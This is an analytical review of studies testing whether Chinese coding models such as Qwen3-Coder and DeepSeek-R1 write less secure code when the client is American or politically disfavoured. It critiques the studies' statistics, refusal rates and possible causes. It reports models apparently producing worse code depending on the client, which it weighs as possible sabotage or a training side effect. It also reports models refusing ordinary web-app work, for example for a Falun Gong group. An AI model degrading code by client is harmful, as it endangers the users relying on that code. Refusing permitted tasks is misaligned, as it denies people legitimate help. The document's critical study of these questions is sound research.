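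The main comparison is between requests that name no client and requests that name "a United States federal agency". Help Net Security describes the test as a request for an internal administration console. Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model from Alibaba, had a vulnerability score 130% higher for the agency. The score rose by 20% for one of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and by 5% for the other. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6's improved by 18%. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, which weakens the company's broader claim that Chinese models write less secure code.

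These numbers are changes in an average score, not in the share of vulnerable programs. The appendix does not give the formula for the score or the number of programs behind each result. Each result may be based on a small number of programs. Testing every combination of model, task, wording and language once would take 2,160 runs, and the whole study had 3,389, including separate tests of refusals and of longer descriptions of the user. If the company ran every combination at least once, it ran most of them no more than twice, although it repeated key tests up to 15 times.

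If the score is the average number of flaws per program, starts at about 1.5, and is based on 15 programs each time, chance alone would commonly change it by about 30% in either direction. The increases of 5% and 20% and Claude's 18% improvement could therefore easily be due to chance, though an increase of 130% would be hard to attribute to it.

The longer descriptions of the user are less well matched than the short phrases. The neutral version describes the model only as a senior software engineer, while the American version mentions classified systems, security reviews and military cybersecurity standards. Any difference in results between these two could come from the security instructions rather than the nationality. The Chinese version also mentions security reviews, but it cites different standards and describes a different employer.

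### Refusals that Booz Allen measured on other tasks

Refusals alone cannot explain why only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, though Booz Allen attributes the loss to them. In its own tests, the five models refused an average of 35% of requests on tasks chosen to be politically sensitive. If all the runs had been that sensitive and evenly divided among the models, about 1,200 would have ended in refusal, leaving 2,200. Other runs must have gone unscored for different reasons. For example, an audit produces a list of flaws instead of a program, and the published results leave out Mandarin.

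The refusal rates come from 20 prompts that the company wrote separately. They ask for work such as simulating an invasion, detecting Chinese hackers or auditing the code of a weapons system. None asks for the administration console from the vulnerability comparison, so the published figures do not include the console's completion rate with no client named or with a federal agency as the client.

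Refusals also occurred on ordinary tasks. The appendix quotes DeepSeek V4-Pro's reasoning for refusing to write a standard web application for a Falun Gong organisation. But nothing suggests that requests for federal agencies were refused in the same way, and for Qwen3-Coder we can calculate how high the refusal rate would have to be to explain the results.

Leaving out refused requests can raise an average score only by a limited amount. If the score cannot be negative, Qwen3-Coder completed every neutral request, and its code was no worse for the agency, then completing a share c of the agency's requests could multiply its average score by at most 1/c. It would reach that limit only if every refused program would have been flawless. For refusals to multiply the score by 2.3, Qwen3-Coder would have had to refuse at least 57% of the agency's requests. It refused 54% of the tasks designed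 to provoke refusals, so it seems very unlikely to have refused more than that for an administration console. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain most of its increase. For the models whose scores rose by 20% and 5%, refusing 17% and 5% of requests could explain the whole increase.

Among the Chinese models, refusal rates on the sensitive prompts were 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At least three of these rates conflict with the text of the appendix, which states that every Chinese model refused the China version of each task "in all cases" and completed the Russia version. If the rates cover only prompts about China, all four should be 100%. If they cover all 20 prompts, of which 11 concern China and nine concern Russia, all four should be 55%, and only Qwen3-Coder's would fit. In the webinar transcript on Booz Allen's page *There are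 major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the presenters used the weaker phrase "every time or almost every time".

The Russia versions are still a good idea, because a model that refuses to simulate a Chinese invasion but agrees to simulate a Russian one is not simply avoiding military work. However, two of the 11 prompts about China, an application for whistleblowers and one for Uyghurs living abroad, have no Russian counterpart. A whistleblower platform is also the example printed above the company's chart of refusal rates. MiniMax's 80% needs particular care, because the reasoning Booz Allen quotes from that model refers to a rule against helping with any military activity, which would also apply to Russia.

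The Russian comparison covers only refusals, so it cannot show whether the increase in vulnerabilities is specific to China or to the United States. The company's other controls could help show this, but it has not published vulnerability scores for any of them. They include harmless clients, such as a restaurant, and the Islamic State, which models might refuse for reasons unrelated to Beijing. If Qwen3-Coder's score also rose by 130% for the restaurant, the same rise for the federal agency would no longer be remarkable.

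### Hirundo's test of one application

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes Hirundo's test of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. The model built the same web service hundreds of times for different clients. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, so the researchers could attack each running application instead of asking another model to judge it. This removes the risk that a judge reacts to the client's name.

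The model built 190 applications for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the American contractor's applications and 59% of the Chinese contractor's, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, gives this difference of 11 percentage points as a relative increase of 19%.

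If no applications were dropped from either group of 190, the counts work out to 133 and 112, and the p-value is about 0.02. That is about as strong statistically as CrowdStrike's Tibet comparison, with far fewer clients to choose from. But Luria also highlights two other gaps. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets. When the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's applications were 27% more likely to be open to attack than those for neutral clients. The usual correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, which the first gap, at about 0.02, narrowly misses.

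The comparison between the two contractors also cannot show whether the model wrote worse code than usual for the American company or better code than usual for the Chinese one. Distinguishing these requires a neutral baseline, and Hirundo included two: a prompt with no client and one naming the football fan club.

How the study handled applications that did not work affects what its percentages mean. BaxBench usually scores only applications that pass its functional tests. Luria explains that this rule would have excluded most of what such a small model writes, so Hirundo attacked every application that ran. Every application it counted as open to attack was a live service where users could sign up and log in. Including every application that ran keeps more programs in the comparison, but many of them must have been incomplete, which can make them look safer.

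An application that never started could not count as open to attack. If Hirundo kept such applications in the denominator, the published rates measure vulnerable code per request, and a difference in how many applications ran could produce the gap. Suppose that 90% of the American contractor's applications ran but only 76% of the Chinese contractor's, and that attacks succeeded against 78% of the running applications for both. The overall rates would be 70% and 59%, even though the running code was equally secure. If Hirundo instead left out the applications that did not run, the rates describe scored code and could suffer from selection bias. The published rates do not show which method Hirundo used, because they are whole percentages that fit a denominator of 190 applications and many smaller ones.

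Hirundo offers a modified version of Qwen3-Coder and reports that none of the three gaps remained in it. The modified version received the same number of requests as the original, so its gap between the two contractors has a margin of sampling error of about ten points. Even if that gap was exactly zero, the recalculated p-value for the drop from 11 points is about 0.11. The result fits the company's claim that the modification removed the difference, but Luria goes too far in calling it proof.

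### How far the studies confirm one another

Hirundo's test is the closest of these studies to a replication, because Booz Allen had also found that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for an American client. Hirundo's use of real attacks makes the agreement more persuasive. The effect sizes can't be compared, because Booz Allen measured the change in a score between a federal agency and no client, whereas Hirundo measured the share of applications open to attack for two defence contractors. Booz Allen also does not say which size of Qwen3-Coder it tested.

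CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 point the other way. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* cites a *Post* report that the model's most secure code was for American clients. The studies do not support a general rule that Chinese models write worse code for Americans, though different models may have different biases.

CrowdStrike reports that its findings also hold for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, often in a more extreme form. That version was trained on the larger model's answers, so the result is not independent confirmation. Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly because CrowdStrike's post lists the client descriptions but not the 50 tasks. Booz Allen prints its eight tasks and most of its prompts, with some names removed, which makes its vulnerability comparison easier to repeat. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran detected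 no effect of naming a critical sector in their industry benchmark, but they did not test political clients.

Later summaries make the evidence look more consistent than it is. Luria writes that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, but that figure applies only to requests involving industrial control systems in Tibet. Luria also describes the two earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors, but Booz Allen states that the models it tested did not generate backdoors, and CrowdStrike did not claim to have found any.

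Whether the prompts are realistic is also disputed. A European researcher objected that developers do not tell a model whom they work for. In the webinar, the Booz Allen presenters replied that people at start-ups often do, for example when they ask for a login page that must meet government standards. Companies can also put such details in a system prompt. Even if the objection is right, an effect could still exist, though it would matter less often in practice.

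### What could have caused the differences

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain its results, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. A model trained to follow the Chinese government's positions might learn to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with negative qualities and then behave badly when their names appear. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment.

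The *Post* listed three further possibilities. DeepSeek might be sabotaging some clients on government orders, its training data might contain poorer code from places such as Tibet, or the model might conclude by itself that a rebellious region should receive flawed code. The webinar adds a less political mechanism. The Booz Allen presenters said that some Chinese models responded to a plain coding task for a federal agency with up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code.

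| Explanation | What it predicts | How the published results fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Worse code for clients that Beijing opposes | Fits Qwen3-Coder's code for American clients, but not DeepSeek-R1's |
| Side effect of training | Worse code for any client the model associates with something bad | Fits the high rate for the Islamic State |
| Uneven training data | Worse code for places with few good examples | Fits DeepSeek-R1's secure code for American clients, but not Qwen3-Coder's results |
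| Distraction or less effort | Long reasoning about the client, then shorter or less complete programs | Fits the webinar's account, but no study gives counts |
| Selection | No difference where the model refuses nothing | Cannot explain a gap for Tibet, but could explain part of the one for the Islamic State |

Researchers can use the data to test selection more directly than any other explanation, and completion rates for each context would settle much of the question. Refusals are a more serious concern for the Islamic State and Falun Gong results than for Qwen3-Coder's 130% increase.

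The Islamic State result is also the best available evidence against explaining the pattern by Chinese politics alone. Western models refuse to help that group too, and DeepSeek-R1 refused it more often than it refused Falun Gong. If DeepSeek-R1 also wrote its worst code for the Islamic State, general disapproval of the client may matter more than Beijing's priorities. Booz Allen's unpublished scores for the group could show whether newer models follow the same pattern.

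Researchers could test the distraction explanation by naming clients that are unusual but harmless, such as a film crew or a chess club for beekeepers. If a model reasons at length about these clients and then writes worse code, distraction could explain the effect without politics. This is harder to check for Qwen3-Coder, the model with the largest change, because Booz Allen could see only part of its reasoning. One of the company's selected examples shows hesitation followed by poor code, but a single example cannot show how often this happens. In that example, MiniMax's reasoning included the option of refusing a military task and quoted its rule, and the program it then wrote tried to load six software packages that do not exist.

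Deliberate sabotage and an accidental side effect of training could each lead a model to write the same code for a given client. More requests, better judges and complete refusal records would measure the difference between clients more accurately, but they would not show why the developers trained the model as they did. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as the training data, internal instructions or the people who built the model.
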